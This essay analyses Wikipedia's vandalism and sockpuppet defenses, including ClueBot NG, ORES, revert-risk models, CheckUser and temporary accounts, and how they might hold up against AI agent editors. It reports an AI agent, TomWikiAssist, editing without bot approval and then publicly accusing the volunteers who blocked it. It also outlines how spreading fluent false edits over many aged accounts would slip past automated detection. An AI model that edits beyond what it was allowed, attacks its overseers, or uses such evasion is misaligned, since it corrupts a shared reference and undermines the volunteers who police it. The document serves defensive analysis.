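# Wikipedia's defenses against manipulation, and which of them would work on large numbers of AI editors

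## How an encyclopedia that anyone can edit defends itself

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and that almost anyone can edit, usually without asking permission. It began on January 15, 2001. By December 2025 it had more than 66 million articles in 342 languages, about 7 million of them in English, according to *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center review of the site's figures. Over the past decade people have opened its articles about 508 million times a day. Each language edition makes its own rules, and the rules below are those of the English edition, the largest.

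A site with that many readers attracts jokers, advertisers and political campaigners. Since almost nobody checks an edit before it appears, most of Wikipedia's defenses work afterwards. Volunteers and software look for bad edits, undo them, and stop the people who keep making them.

### The life of a bad edit

In early 2017 someone added a photograph of Paul Ryan, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to Wikipedia's list of invertebrates, with the explanation that he had no spine. What happens to edits like this one is fairly predictable.

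When the person presses the save button, a filter compares the change with patterns typical of vandalism, such as common insults. A photograph with a polite caption gets through. The new version is then public at once, and the next reader sees it. (There are exceptions. Administrators can put a page under protection, a setting that limits who may edit it, and Wikipedia has tried systems that hold some edits for review, especially in biographies of living people.)

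Wikipedia keeps every version of every page and lists them all on a history page, with the time, the account responsible and the editor's short explanation. This makes damage easy to repair, so if a vandal empties an article, anyone can restore the previous text. According to Wikipedia's statistics page, the current text of all the English edition's pages takes up about 166 gigabytes, and the text of all their versions takes up about 28,600 gigabytes, some 170 times as much.

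The edit is next checked by software. ClueBot NG, a program that two volunteers built in 2010, uses machine learning to detect vandalism. It reverts the clearest cases automatically, which means it makes a new edit that restores the previous text. People review the doubtful cases. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025) describes how programs put suspect edits in a queue and an editor decides whether to revert them and send a warning. A program can alert administrators when an account has collected several warnings.

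Volunteers also check edits themselves. A public feed of recent changes lists each edit as it arrives. The English edition had 62 million edits in 2025, or about two a second. Registered editors can keep a watchlist of pages whose changes they want to see. Readers catch some of the bad edits that volunteers miss, but the median article gets about one view a week, so a bad edit there can last a long time.

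Anyone who finds a bad edit can revert it, without any special rank. Reverts make up roughly 4–6% of all edits. If that share held for the English edition in 2025, editors and bots made between 2.5 and 3.7 million reverts that year. Some of these will have come from disagreements between well-meaning people rather than from repairing damage.

Believable lies are harder to spot than obvious vandalism. In May 2005, someone added false and defamatory statements to the biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler, linking him to the assassination of President Kennedy. Nobody noticed until September, when a friend of Seigenthaler's found them, and websites that copied Wikipedia's text kept showing them for three weeks after the correction. The English Wikipedia responded by requiring a registered account to start a new article. The software is much better now, but patrollers skimming a feed of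 edits still mostly notice ones that look wrong, and they can miss false statements that read like ordinary biography, as these did.

Reverting an edit leaves its author free to make it again. Editors therefore post warnings in up to four steps, assuming good faith in the mildest and announcing a block in the last. A block is a technical measure that stops an account or network address from editing but not from reading. Only administrators can impose blocks, which are officially meant to prevent further damage, not to punish. Wikipedia's blocking policy allows administrators to skip the warnings for accounts that only vandalize and for bots that run without approval. Those blocks usually have no end date.

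Nearly every such action goes into a public log. Ryan McGrady, who studies social media platforms, went through the logs of all 20 million blocks on the English edition over two decades and summarizes the results in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers*. Many of those blocks were preventive, because administrators use bots to block proxies (services such as VPNs that conceal where a user is connecting from) before anyone has misused them. Excluding proxies, vandalism once accounted for most blocks but now accounts for about a quarter. Blocks have risen for promotional editing and for sockpuppetry, in which one person secretly runs several accounts to deceive others or escape a sanction, so more of the people whom administrators now block had something to gain.

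### Who does what

Ordinary editors do most of the defending. In early 2026, about 286,000 accounts edited the English Wikipedia in a month, and about 37,000 of them edited more than five times. Editors write articles, revert bad edits, warn the people who made them, and argue on the talk page attached to each article. They settle these arguments by what Wikipedia calls consensus, in which the outcome is supposed to depend on the strength of the arguments under Wikipedia's policies rather than on a count of votes.

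Administrators are experienced volunteers chosen by other editors. Under Wikipedia's policy on administrators, they can block accounts and IP addresses and protect or delete pages, but they may not use these powers to gain an advantage in a dispute. They have no more say than other editors over what an article should contain. The English edition had 813 administrators in March 2026, down from almost 1,800 in 2011. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) reports that administrators across all languages perform over a million administrative actions a year.

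A much smaller group has access to a tool called CheckUser, which shows the network addresses and browser data behind an account. They use it to find out whether several accounts belong to one person. Other editors cannot see this information, and CheckUser access gives the group no extra control over articles.

The Arbitration Committee, which dates from December 2003, is the closest thing Wikipedia has to a court. Editors elect its members, who numbered 15 in October 2025. It makes binding decisions in serious cases of misconduct, including misconduct by administrators. The interview *The Internet Still Works* describes how disputes usually reach it. Editors who disagree should first stop and talk. If that fails, they can bring in outside editors or ask for a wider discussion. Administrators can step in next, and arbitrators make the final decision.

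The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit funded by donations, hosts the site, and its employees stay out of these disputes. As McGrady points out in the Techdirt article, the foundation also cannot hire more moderators when the work increases, the way a commercial platform would.

### Scripted bots and AI agents

Many of Wikipedia's editors are bots, which are accounts that edit automatically. Wikipedia's bot policy requires each bot to have approval and its own account. Most bots fix mistakes, add links or do administrative chores.

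Estimates of the share of edits made by bots vary. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives about 15% of contributions, and *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) gives as much as 16.5% of edits to the English edition. Both figures come from earlier literature, from 2023 and 2021. Wikipedia's statistics page has more recent counts. In 2025, bots made 11 million of the English edition's 62 million edits, or about 18%. Across all languages, they made 47 million of 172 million, or 27%, partly because some editions rely on bots far more heavily. For example, bots created most of the articles in the second-largest edition, which is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. Seets and colleagues give a much higher figure, nearly 40% for 2024. It seems to cover all languages too, since the 5.7 edits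 a second that they give alongside it is about three times the English rate.

Nearly all of these bots are scripts, which follow steps written in advance. The first, in 2002, turned US census results into articles about places. A script like that always produces the same article from the same table, and a person who reads the code can predict what it will do. Its mistakes tend to be the same on every page, which makes the damage easy to find.

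An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose and carry out its own steps, such as searching, writing and editing. Its operator, the person or organization that runs it and is responsible for it, may give it only a general goal.

A clear example is TomWikiAssist, an account that began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) names its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer at Covexent, and reports that the agent researched and wrote new articles autonomously. The articles covered Long Bets, Constitutional AI and scalable oversight. "I chose them myself," the agent later wrote, in a passage that ForkLog quotes. An agent's account of its own choices is weak evidence of how it made them, but the census bot could not have chosen a topic at all, nor could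 it have done what TomWikiAssist did next. When a volunteer asked about its edits, TomWikiAssist answered that it was an AI. Another volunteer, Ilyas Lebleu, blocked it for operating as an unapproved bot. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent later accused human editors of misconduct and gave its own version of events on a blog.

### Four conditions

Wikipedia built its defenses to handle human editors, and they depend on four conditions that hold fairly well for people. A bad edit takes more effort to make than to undo, accounts can be tied to whoever runs them, people who agree have reached their views independently, and a sanction hurts the person sanctioned. Later sections test each defense against these conditions.

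Vandalism normally takes more work to make than to undo, as the invertebrate joke shows. Someone had to think of it, find a photograph, place it on the page and write the explanation, and anyone who saw the result could remove it in a moment. As long as that difference holds, a small number of volunteers can hold off a large number of vandals. The difference shrinks as bad edits become more plausible, because checking a paragraph with citations means opening the sources and reading them. Such paragraphs used to be rarer because they also took effort to write, but a language model can produce one in seconds. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu says in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

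Linking accounts to their owners depends on traces such as network addresses. In August 2007 Virgil Griffith released WikiScanner, a public database that matched edits made without an account to the organizations that owned the network addresses they came from. That same month Dutch media reported that Wikipedia had blocked several addresses at the public broadcaster Nederlandse Publieke Omroep for adding false and defamatory information. Those addresses led to a building with a limited number of people in it. Proxies hide where an edit came from, so administrators block them in advance. An agent on a rented server may hide its operator too, because its address leads to a hosting company with thousands of customers, and one operator can run many agents under different names.

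Independence matters because Wikipedia treats agreement as evidence, even though it does not count votes. Suppose that each of five editors judges a source correctly 70% of the time. If they judge separately, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them repeat the fifth, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, but the discussion page will look the same. Wikipedia's rule against canvassing, or calling in supporters to sway a discussion, protects against this. In 2026 editors applied it when they indefinitely banned Larry Sanger, one of the site's founders. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reports that they found Sanger had called on followers elsewhere to influence Wikipedia's content. In a statement reprinted in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the administrator who closed the discussion cited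 general agreement among participants on that point. With AI agents there may be no canvassing to find, because a hundred copies of one model, given similar instructions, can reach the same opinion for the same reasons without communicating.

Sanctions work partly because people want to keep what they would lose with an account. For a volunteer who has edited for ten years, that includes a reputation, the trust of colleagues, a hobby, and perhaps an administrator's position. TomWikiAssist's account was only a few days old. On March 12, TomWikiAssist conceded on its blog that it had made bulk edits without seeking approval and called the block "fair", but it also complained about its treatment. Gizmodo, which quotes the post, doubts how far a bot can take offense at all. The block served its official purpose of stopping edits from that account. Whether it also deterred anything depends on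 the operator, who could have replaced the account in minutes.

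## Software that detects and reverts vandalism

Software is the easiest of Wikipedia's defenses to scale up. If edits increase tenfold, the people who run a detection program can rent more computers, but they can't add volunteers on demand. However, the programs mostly detect the habits of human vandals, so scaling them up may help less against AI agents.

### How ClueBot NG judges an edit

Earlier anti-vandalism bots on the English Wikipedia used lists of banned words and simple rules. They caught about 5–10% of vandalism and made many mistakes, because most rude words have some legitimate use in an encyclopedia. ClueBot NG works from examples instead. According to its makers' description on Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, volunteers sort past edits into vandalism and constructive edits, and the program uses both sets to calculate what vandalism tends to look like.

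The program starts with the words that an edit adds. For each word, it has counted how many vandal edits and how many constructive edits added it, and it uses the two counts to estimate the probability that the edit is vandalism. An insult raises the probability, while a word that vandals rarely use, such as "hydraulic", lowers it. The program also keeps a separate set of counts for two-word phrases.

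The word results then go into a neural network, along with many other statistics about the edit. The network is a program that learns from examples how much weight to give each input in combination with the others. With it, the bot can leave alone an edit that contains a rude word but otherwise looks normal, and can catch vandalism made of words for which it has no counts. The network outputs a score from 0 to 1, which is higher the more the edit resembles past vandalism.

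The bot reverts edits that score above a threshold. Its operators choose a maximum false-positive rate, the share of good edits the bot may revert by mistake. The program then tests thresholds on edits that are already labeled as good or vandalism and were not used to train it, and picks the one that catches the most vandalism without exceeding that rate.

Even after flagging an edit as vandalism, the bot leaves it alone if the account is on a list of trusted users, or has made enough edits and received few enough warnings. It also reverts the same person on the same page only once a day, except on a list of specially marked pages. On other pages, both good-faith editors and vandals can therefore repeat a reverted edit without the bot removing it again that day. If the bot goes wrong, any administrator can switch it off by changing one page to "False".

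### How many mistakes to allow

ClueBot NG had its trial in November 2010. Its operators began with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and soon halved it to 0.25%, or one good edit in 400, at which the bot caught more than half of all vandalism. Because good edits greatly outnumber bad ones, even this rate produces many wrong reverts. In Wikipedia's ClueBot NG approval request, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), an editor called Stepheng3 estimated how many. If one edit in ten is malicious and the bot catches 60% of those, then out of 1,000 edits it would rightly revert 60 and wrongly revert about two, so about one revert in 28 would be a mistake. At 2,500 reverts a day, that is about 90 mistakes. Most of the people affected had made fewer than ten edits, and Stepheng3 thought that a newcomer whose contribution vanished within three seconds was unlikely to come back.

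Christopher Breneman, who wrote the bot's detection engine, replied that it was wrong to assume they would all leave, and that the bot freed volunteers to write articles. Later research supports Stepheng3's view, at least for automated patrolling in general. Halfaker and Geiger (*ORES*, 2019) summarize studies that attribute a steady decline in the number of editors to quality-control tools and form-letter warnings, which made Wikipedia less welcoming to newcomers.

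On November 29 Breneman raised the threshold until the bot made no mistakes on the 963 good edits in its test set, and he estimated the new false-positive rate at about 0.1%. The estimate was rough, because a bot with a true rate of 0.3% would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of making no mistakes on 963 edits. The user page later gave figures based on edits that at least two people had reviewed. Recall, the share of vandalism the bot caught, was about 40% at the 0.1% setting and about 55% at 0.25%. The lower setting therefore reduced false positives by more than half and recall by about a quarter.

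A 2024 copy of the page still shows both figures, with 0.1% as the current setting. No newer figures seem to exist for the English edition, so it is unknown how much vandalism ClueBot NG catches today.

### When the bot went down

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments and found that reverts took almost twice as long without the bot. During the outages, editors and other tools reverted a smaller share of new edits than usual, but they eventually caught up.

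So the bot mainly made reverts faster. That matters because readers see the damage until it is reverted, but Wikipedia could do without the bot for a while. It may not be able to during a flood of machine-written edits. In 2011 the volunteers had to take over a normal amount of vandalism, much of it obvious enough for a 2010 program to spot. AI agents could leave them with far more edits that each take longer to judge. The study also counted damage only when someone reverted it, so it missed any that nobody found.

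### Filters before the edit, scores after it

ClueBot NG works between two other layers of defense. Filters check each edit when it is saved and, according to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022), catch many bad ones before publication. Software also scores the recent changes that patrollers review.

Edit filters are rules, written by volunteers, that might stop new accounts from emptying long articles or limit how many pages one account can change in a minute. Filters are cruder than a neural network, but people can read them. Peter Karlsen, who criticized ClueBot NG during its 2010 trial, pointed out that when a filter stops a good edit, someone can usually change the rule to prevent the same mistake. ClueBot NG's makers often could not tell why their network had made a mistake.

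The scoring models come from the Wikimedia Foundation. ORES, the older system, scores each edit, and people or tools built by others decide what to do about it. Halfaker and Geiger report results for its English damage model on a test set of 19,445 edits, of which 743 were damaging. At its standard setting, the model caught 412 of the damaging edits and missed 331. It also flagged 713 good edits, so nearly two-thirds of its flags were false alarms.

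A bot that reverted edits with that many false alarms would do serious harm, but a person reviewing a list of suspect edits can skip them. Halfaker and Geiger calculate that reviewing all 290,000 edits that people then made each day across every language would take 483 hours, even at an aggressive ten edits a minute. Reviewing only the tenth that a model rates most suspicious, which contains almost all of the most blatant vandalism, would take 48 hours.

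Patrollers who want to catch more damaging edits have to review more edits overall. In a 2017 Wikimedia post, *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"*, Aaron Halfaker showed that catching 90% of damaging edits with ORES meant reviewing 23% of all edits, of which only about 13% would be damaging. An edit needed a score of only 0.09 to be included in that review, but Halfaker warned against reading scores as probabilities, so a score of 0.09 does not mean the edit had a 9% chance of being damaging.

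The foundation's newer models estimate "revert risk", the chance that someone will revert an edit. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model, trained on six months of edits in 47 languages. Given one reverted edit and one unreverted edit, the model scored the reverted edit higher 88% of the time, compared with 84% for ORES and 50% for random guessing.

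In a more recent test on live data, engineers ran a revert-risk model over edits made since August 2024 for Wikimedia's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*. They set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 15%, meaning that the model flagged 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted. On the German Wikipedia, it caught 108,265 of 135,169 reverted edits, or 80%, but also flagged 486,875 that nobody had reverted. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 97% of reverted edits on the Lithuanian Wikipedia and 30% on the Malay one. The engineers wanted the scores for a dashboard that shows moderators suspicious edits, where a 15% false-positive rate is tolerable.

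### Automoderator

Automoderator, the foundation's tool, automatically reverts edits based on their revert-risk scores in communities that choose to use it. In Wikimedia's *Baseline*, the team set a target of 90% precision, meaning that nine out of ten of the tool's reverts should remove real vandalism. Automoderator has already replaced a volunteer's bot on the Spanish Wikipedia. The foundation lists eight other editions, including the English one, that have their own anti-vandalism bots, and it would like to offer them the tool too.

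The first comparison shows how hard the threshold is to get right. Wikimedia's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* covers 4,508 edits from the last week of January 2026 on the Simple English Wikipedia, an edition in basic vocabulary. The bot there had reverted about 32 of them, and Automoderator would have reverted about 580. All the people and bots on the site together had reverted only 509, so at least 70 of Automoderator's reverts, and probably many more, would have undone edits that nobody else had reverted. Wikimedia's team had taken the threshold from an analysis of the Indonesian Wikipedia, where it was supposed to give an error rate of about 1%, and concluded that it was probably wrong for Simple English.

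In the same comparison, the existing bot on Simple English Wikipedia has a "false positive rate" of 6.2%, and the one on Romanian Wikipedia has a rate of 1.7%. These are percentages of the bots' reverts that someone else later undid (about two reverts on Simple English), so they aren't comparable to ClueBot NG's 0.1%, which is a percentage of all good edits. People in the 2010 trial argued at length over the same confusion between the two measures.

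### What fluent writing takes away

Nobody seems to have published a test of ClueBot NG, ORES or the revert-risk models on damaging edits written by a language model. The closest test is *TSM-Bench*, which found that detectors of machine-written text lost 10–40% of their accuracy on realistic Wikipedia editing tasks, but those detectors look for AI authorship, not vandalism. Conclusions about the vandalism detectors therefore have to be based on how they work.

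Vandalism-detection software can't rely on crude words or clumsy formatting to catch AI agents. If an agent inserts a false date in good encyclopedic prose, ClueBot NG's word counts don't help detect it. They lower the edit's vandalism score, because vandals rarely use that vocabulary. Language models also write Wikipedia's markup competently.

The software relies heavily on information about the account behind an edit. In the revert-risk model, the most influential input is whether the editor is logged in. A rule that flagged every logged-out edit would score 75% on the test where the full model scores 88%. When the model already had information about the user, adding language-model analysis of the text raised its score only from 87% to 88%. ORES relied on the account even more. It flagged logged-out editors' edits at 20 times the rate of registered users' edits, although they were reverted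 at only about eight times the rate. An AI agent can avoid being treated as a logged-out editor by registering an account, which it can do in its first minute.

ClueBot NG does not revert edits by accounts that have enough edits and few warnings. The rule is sensible for people, who need several evenings to make a few dozen useful edits. An AI agent might make that many in an hour by fixing typos, and the bot would then leave its edits alone, however high their vandalism scores.

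A detector that learns from examples also does badly on kinds of edits the examples lack. During the 2010 trial, ClueBot NG put a two-word obscenity back into an article in the same second that a volunteer removed it. Breneman explained that the training examples contained few or no edits that reverted vandalism. Trokhymovych and colleagues left bot edits out of the revert-risk model's data because they wanted to study people. They also left out edits that create new pages, so the articles that TomWikiAssist started in March 2026 would have been outside the model's scope. Because the model learns from what people reverted, a lie that everyone missed goes into the training data as a good edit.

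Engineers can fix some of this by training new models on machine-written damage, once patrollers have found and reverted enough of it. The models are also getting better at interpreting text. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych and Baeza-Yates, 2025) describes a detector for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of structured facts, that converts every change into text and uses a single language model to classify it. It outperformed the system then in use. But a model can't tell from the text of an edit alone that a plausible date is wrong.

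### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a bot with ClueBot NG's old figures of 40% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate checks 100,000 edits, of which 5,000 are bad. The bad edits then increase tenfold to 50,000, while the good ones stay at 95,000. In one case recall stays at 40%, and in the other it falls to 5% because the bad edits are well written.

| Case | Bad edits | Caught | Left for people | Good edits lost |
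|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 40% recall | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 95 |
| Ten times the bad edits, 40% recall | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 95 |
| Ten times the bad edits, 5% recall | 50,000 | 2,500 | 47,500 | 95 |

Most of the increase comes from volume. Even if the bot kept its full recall of 40%, it would leave ten times as many bad edits for people to handle. The loss of recall adds another 17,500. If each remaining bad edit took a volunteer five minutes to check, the work would grow from 250 hours to nearly 4,000, not counting the time volunteers spend on good edits while looking for bad ones.

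The bot's operators might not notice the failure, because the bot makes more reverts than before and a slightly smaller share of them draw complaints. About 4.5% of its reverts are mistakes in the first case and about 3.7% in the last, where it misses 19 out of 20 bad edits. To detect the failure, someone would have to check a random sample of all edits by hand, including ones that look fine.

The operators could lower the threshold, but fluent bad edits and ordinary good ones may get similar scores, in which case a lower threshold would catch more of both. Even in the German results, where people did most of the damage, a bot that reverted everything above the dashboard's threshold would have reverted nearly half a million edits that nobody had objected to.

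### Attacks that the software would still stop

Crude vandalism is still easy to stop when AI agents commit it. A thousand agents adding insults would give ClueBot NG more edits of a kind it already handles well, and it processes most edits in under a second. Agents that paste one text into many articles are also easy to stop. Once a volunteer has spotted the text, a single edit filter can block every further copy, however well written it is.

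An agent that edits quickly can also be detected by its behavior. *VEWS* (2015), an early-warning system for vandals, uses patterns in how an account edits, such as how quickly it moves from one page to the next and whether those pages are related, rather than what it writes. It worked best when combined with the text analysis of ClueBot NG and STiki, a similar tool. It was studied on human vandals, so the result may not carry over in detail to AI agents, but an account that rewrites forty unrelated articles in ten minutes would stand out on any measure of this kind.

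Scores can also help volunteers find bad edits they would not have looked for. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a study of ORES, found that a flag raises the chance of a revert more for registered editors than for unregistered ones, probably because patrollers already watch unregistered editors. For the same reason, a model that was only moderately good at detecting suspicious edits from established accounts would still be useful.

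An operator can get past ClueBot NG by spreading plausible false edits over many registered accounts, giving each account a record of small useful fixes, and having none edit faster than a keen hobbyist. No single edit then gets a high vandalism score, and no single account behaves oddly. The only pattern left is across the accounts, which ClueBot NG misses because it judges edits one at a time.

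## Finding accounts run by the same person

Volunteers do most of the work of comparing accounts. Wikipedia allows editors to have second accounts, and some keep one to avoid harassment or because their government jails people for what they write. But it forbids sockpuppetry, such as using a second account to agree with yourself in a discussion. Volunteers handle these cases in a public procedure called a sockpuppet investigation.

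### From report to block

Suppose an editor loses an argument over a paragraph in a company's article, and a week later a new account restores it. Another editor who notices can file a report comparing the two edits. The evidence is strongest when the edits share something that two strangers probably wouldn't, such as an odd misspelling in the edit summary, the short explanation attached to an edit. The rules on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page require such evidence when the report is filed, and vague reports are not acted on.

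Clerks, who are experienced editors, keep the cases in order. If the person filing a report requests a CheckUser search, a clerk decides whether to endorse the request. A CheckUser, one of the volunteers with access to the search tool, then decides separately whether to run it. Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases* gives two common reasons for a search. Either the behavior is suspicious but not clear enough to justify a block, or the person may have "sleepers", spare accounts that nobody has reported yet. CheckUsers turn down requests about obvious sockpuppets, which an administrator can block without a search. They also won't search an accused editor's account to prove their innocence. A clean result would prove little, since an editor can get one by using a second device on a second connection.

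Wikipedia keeps the network addresses for 90 days after an edit, so a search can't go back further. The browser data have become less useful because Chrome and other browsers now send less detail. On Wikimedia Phabricator, a public site for planning technical work, Wikimedia's engineers proposed asking browsers for the missing details, and noted that this would raise questions about why Wikimedia wanted them.

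The CheckUser then reports how likely it is that the accounts have the same operator, on a scale that runs from "confirmed" through "likely", "possible" and "unlikely" to "unrelated", with "inconclusive" for cases where the data don't help. The underlying addresses stay private. An administrator blocks the accounts and can also have the software block, for 24 hours at a time, any address they try to edit from. A clerk archives the case, usually under the name of the oldest account, so that later reports can refer to it.

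These investigations can take months. A copy of the investigations page from December 11, 2025 lists 80 open cases. In 35 of them, a CheckUser had finished, but nobody had acted on the result. The oldest case had been there since August. Other cases closed within minutes, so the queue consists largely of cases that need more thought.

### Why behavior usually decides the case

A match in CheckUser means two accounts used the same IP address and a similar device. Two students in the same dormitory can match. CheckUser may also fail to connect the accounts of one person who edits from a laptop at home and a phone on the bus. The guide warns volunteers that the tool is "not magic pixie dust" and that behavior alone is enough to decide most cases. An administrator can block accounts based on their edits even when CheckUser finds no connection. Wikipedia's page on dealing with sockpuppets ranks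 behavioral analysis above every other tool. But behavioral analysis can also be wrong, because a friend recruited to support one side can behave much like a sockpuppet.

A list of the pages each account has edited can help identify accounts run by the same person. *Sockpuppet detection in Wikimedia projects* (Wikimedia, 2020) counted 18,491 known groups of sockpuppets on the English edition, with 162,423 accounts between them, or about nine per group. It also examined 996 groups that had been active that year. In 588 of them (59%), shared pages connected all the accounts, directly or through others in the group. For example, if A and B had edited one article, and B and C another, all three were connected. In most of the remaining groups, at least one account shared no page with any other in its group.

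Volunteers had already caught these groups, and one way they catch them is by looking for accounts that edit the same pages. Groups whose accounts avoid each other's pages are probably more common among those still undetected.

### Ten years of invented Russian history

The longest-running failures happen when nobody files a report. Between 2012 and 2022, an editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles on the Chinese Wikipedia about invented events in Russian history. They included a silver mine at Kashin, with details of its soil, and three Tatar uprisings, covered in an article almost as long as a novel. Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to support the articles and the persona. Zhemao used one to pose as a doctoral student at Peking University who knew Zhemao personally. Another had edits dating back to 2010,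 but Zhemao took it over only in 2019, so other editors could not tell from its age who was using it.

An investigation could well have connected these accounts, since Zhemao had two of them talk to each other in public at least once. But an investigation starts with suspicion of abuse, and the accounts seemed to be helping a respected colleague, to whom a veteran editor gave an award in early 2022. A novelist called Yifan uncovered the hoax that June after getting interested in the silver mine while researching a book and looking up its sources. One citation for medieval mining methods led to an article about modern automated mining. Volunteers blocked the accounts and deleted most of the articles within weeks. By then the address records for nearly the whole decade had expired.

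Wikimedia has since built software that can flag suspicious accounts before anyone complains. *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers*, a Wikimedia Phabricator project that finished in late 2025, combined signals of abuse into a list of accounts for CheckUsers to investigate. The engineers have kept most of the details private, which is understandable because sockpuppeteers can also read Phabricator. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the software would have flagged someone like Zhemao.

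### Temporary accounts

Until November 4, 2025, anyone could see the IP address of a person who edited the English Wikipedia without logging in. The site now shows the name of a temporary account instead, such as ~2025-01234-78. *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025) reported that more than a thousand other wikis had already made the change. The main purpose is to protect editors, some of whom risk political persecution.

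The software creates a temporary account when a logged-out person first edits, and ties it to a cookie in their browser. According to Wikipedia's information page on temporary accounts, the account stays with the browser when it changes networks and expires after 90 days. Somebody who clears their cookies or opens a private window gets a new one. To slow down people who do this on purpose, the software limits each IP address to one new temporary account every ten minutes and six a day.

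Temporary accounts make it easier for patrollers to follow a vandal who moves from home to a café, because the name stays the same where previously the address would have changed. But two temporary accounts from one address look unrelated to most editors. Administrators, and editors who request and receive a special right, can still see the addresses and list every temporary account that has used a given one. They may tell others that two temporary accounts share an address if they need to, but they generally can't publish the address itself. According to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*, the policy has since become more explicit and now bars administrators from connecting a temporary account to its address in the public reason for a block.

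Judging by the early numbers, the change seems to have done little harm to patrolling. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared the 30 days before the change with 30 days after it on four large sites, including the English Wikipedia. The numbers of edits, new registrations and blocks did not change significantly. Blocks of network addresses made up a smaller share of the total, as expected, since administrators can block a temporary account instead. The analysis can't show whether more sockpuppets went unnoticed, because unnoticed sockpuppets don't appear in the block counts.

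Outside investigators have lost more, because the new system hides IP addresses from the public. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* listed public IP addresses among the records that made the site easy to study. WikiScanner, a 2007 database, used them to match anonymous edits to organizations. Nobody could build a similar tool from edits made under the new system.

### Matching accounts by their writing

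Researchers have tried for more than a decade to automate the behavioral side of an investigation. The most realistic test so far is in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025), which turned Wikipedia's archive of confirmed sockpuppets into 23,610 tasks, one for each group of accounts run by the same person. In each task, a model has to distinguish the group's edits from edits that other people made to the same articles in the same period, using only each edit's summary and the title of the article.

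Earlier studies had trained their models on a mixture of accounts from each group. Investigators can't do that, since they don't yet know which accounts belong to the group. Raszewski and De Kock therefore trained on the edits of only the busiest account in each group and tested whether the model could recognize the rest. This meant the training data didn't show any differences in how the owner wrote under the other names.

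One account provides very little text to train a model on, sometimes only ten edit summaries. The researchers therefore used meta-learning, which prepares a model to learn quickly from a few examples. They started with a general model, trained a copy of it on one old case, and then shifted the general model slightly toward the trained copy. They repeated this for roughly 12,000 cases. After that, a short round of training was usually enough for the model to learn a new person's habits.

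On 1,355 cases that it had not seen before, the model reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 79. This means that it gives a randomly chosen sockpuppet edit a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary edit 79% of the time. Guessing gets 50 and a perfect model gets 100. The same model without meta-learning got 68. Meta-learning raised precision from 60% to 69% and left recall about the same, at 71%, so it mainly reduced false alarms.

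About a quarter of the edits had no summary, so any model could only guess at those from the information provided. Adding the text of the edits might help a lot. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their system cannot replace human investigators and suggest using it as extra evidence or to decide which accounts to investigate. *Automated Detection of Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia* (Sakib and Spezzano, 2022) reported a higher F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall), 82 compared with 67 for Raszewski and De Kock's system, but on the easier version of the problem.

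Another approach is to group editors by the meaning of their edits. *Identifying Sock-Puppets on Wikipedia* (Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined 1,988 editors of English articles about Ukraine, including 855 whom administrators had blocked. A language model turned each edit into a list of numbers that represented its meaning. The researchers averaged each editor's lists and used a program to group editors with similar averages, producing 176 clusters.

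Most clusters reflected the topic, so vandals and honest editors of the same article ended up together. Six small clusters were more interesting. One had ten editors, including three accounts of a single person who kept changing Ukraine's location from Eastern to Central Europe. Another had seven logged-out editors from one range of IP addresses, all removing a link to the article about Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which Russian-controlled forces shot down in 2014. The method seems to find people who make the same change repeatedly. These results may be a little better than it would get in use, because the researchers chose the settings that best sorted editors by the reason for their block.

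### When sockpuppets are rare

About 34% of the edits in Raszewski and De Kock's data came from sockpuppets. They aimed for two ordinary edits per sockpuppet edit, a ratio they call arbitrary. The share is far lower on the live site, so a detector with 69% precision on their data would be less precise there.

Their figures imply a false-positive rate of 16%. Out of 10,000 edits with the same share of sockpuppet edits as their data, 3,440 come from sockpuppets, and the model catches about 2,440. If those make up 69% of everything it flags, it must also flag about 1,070 of the 6,560 ordinary edits. The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to sets of edits where a smaller share comes from sockpuppets.

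| Share of edits from sockpuppets | Sockpuppet edits flagged, per 10,000 edits | Ordinary edits flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 2,440 | 1,070 | 69% |
| 10% | 710 | 1,470 | 32% |
| 1% | 70 | 1,620 | 4% |

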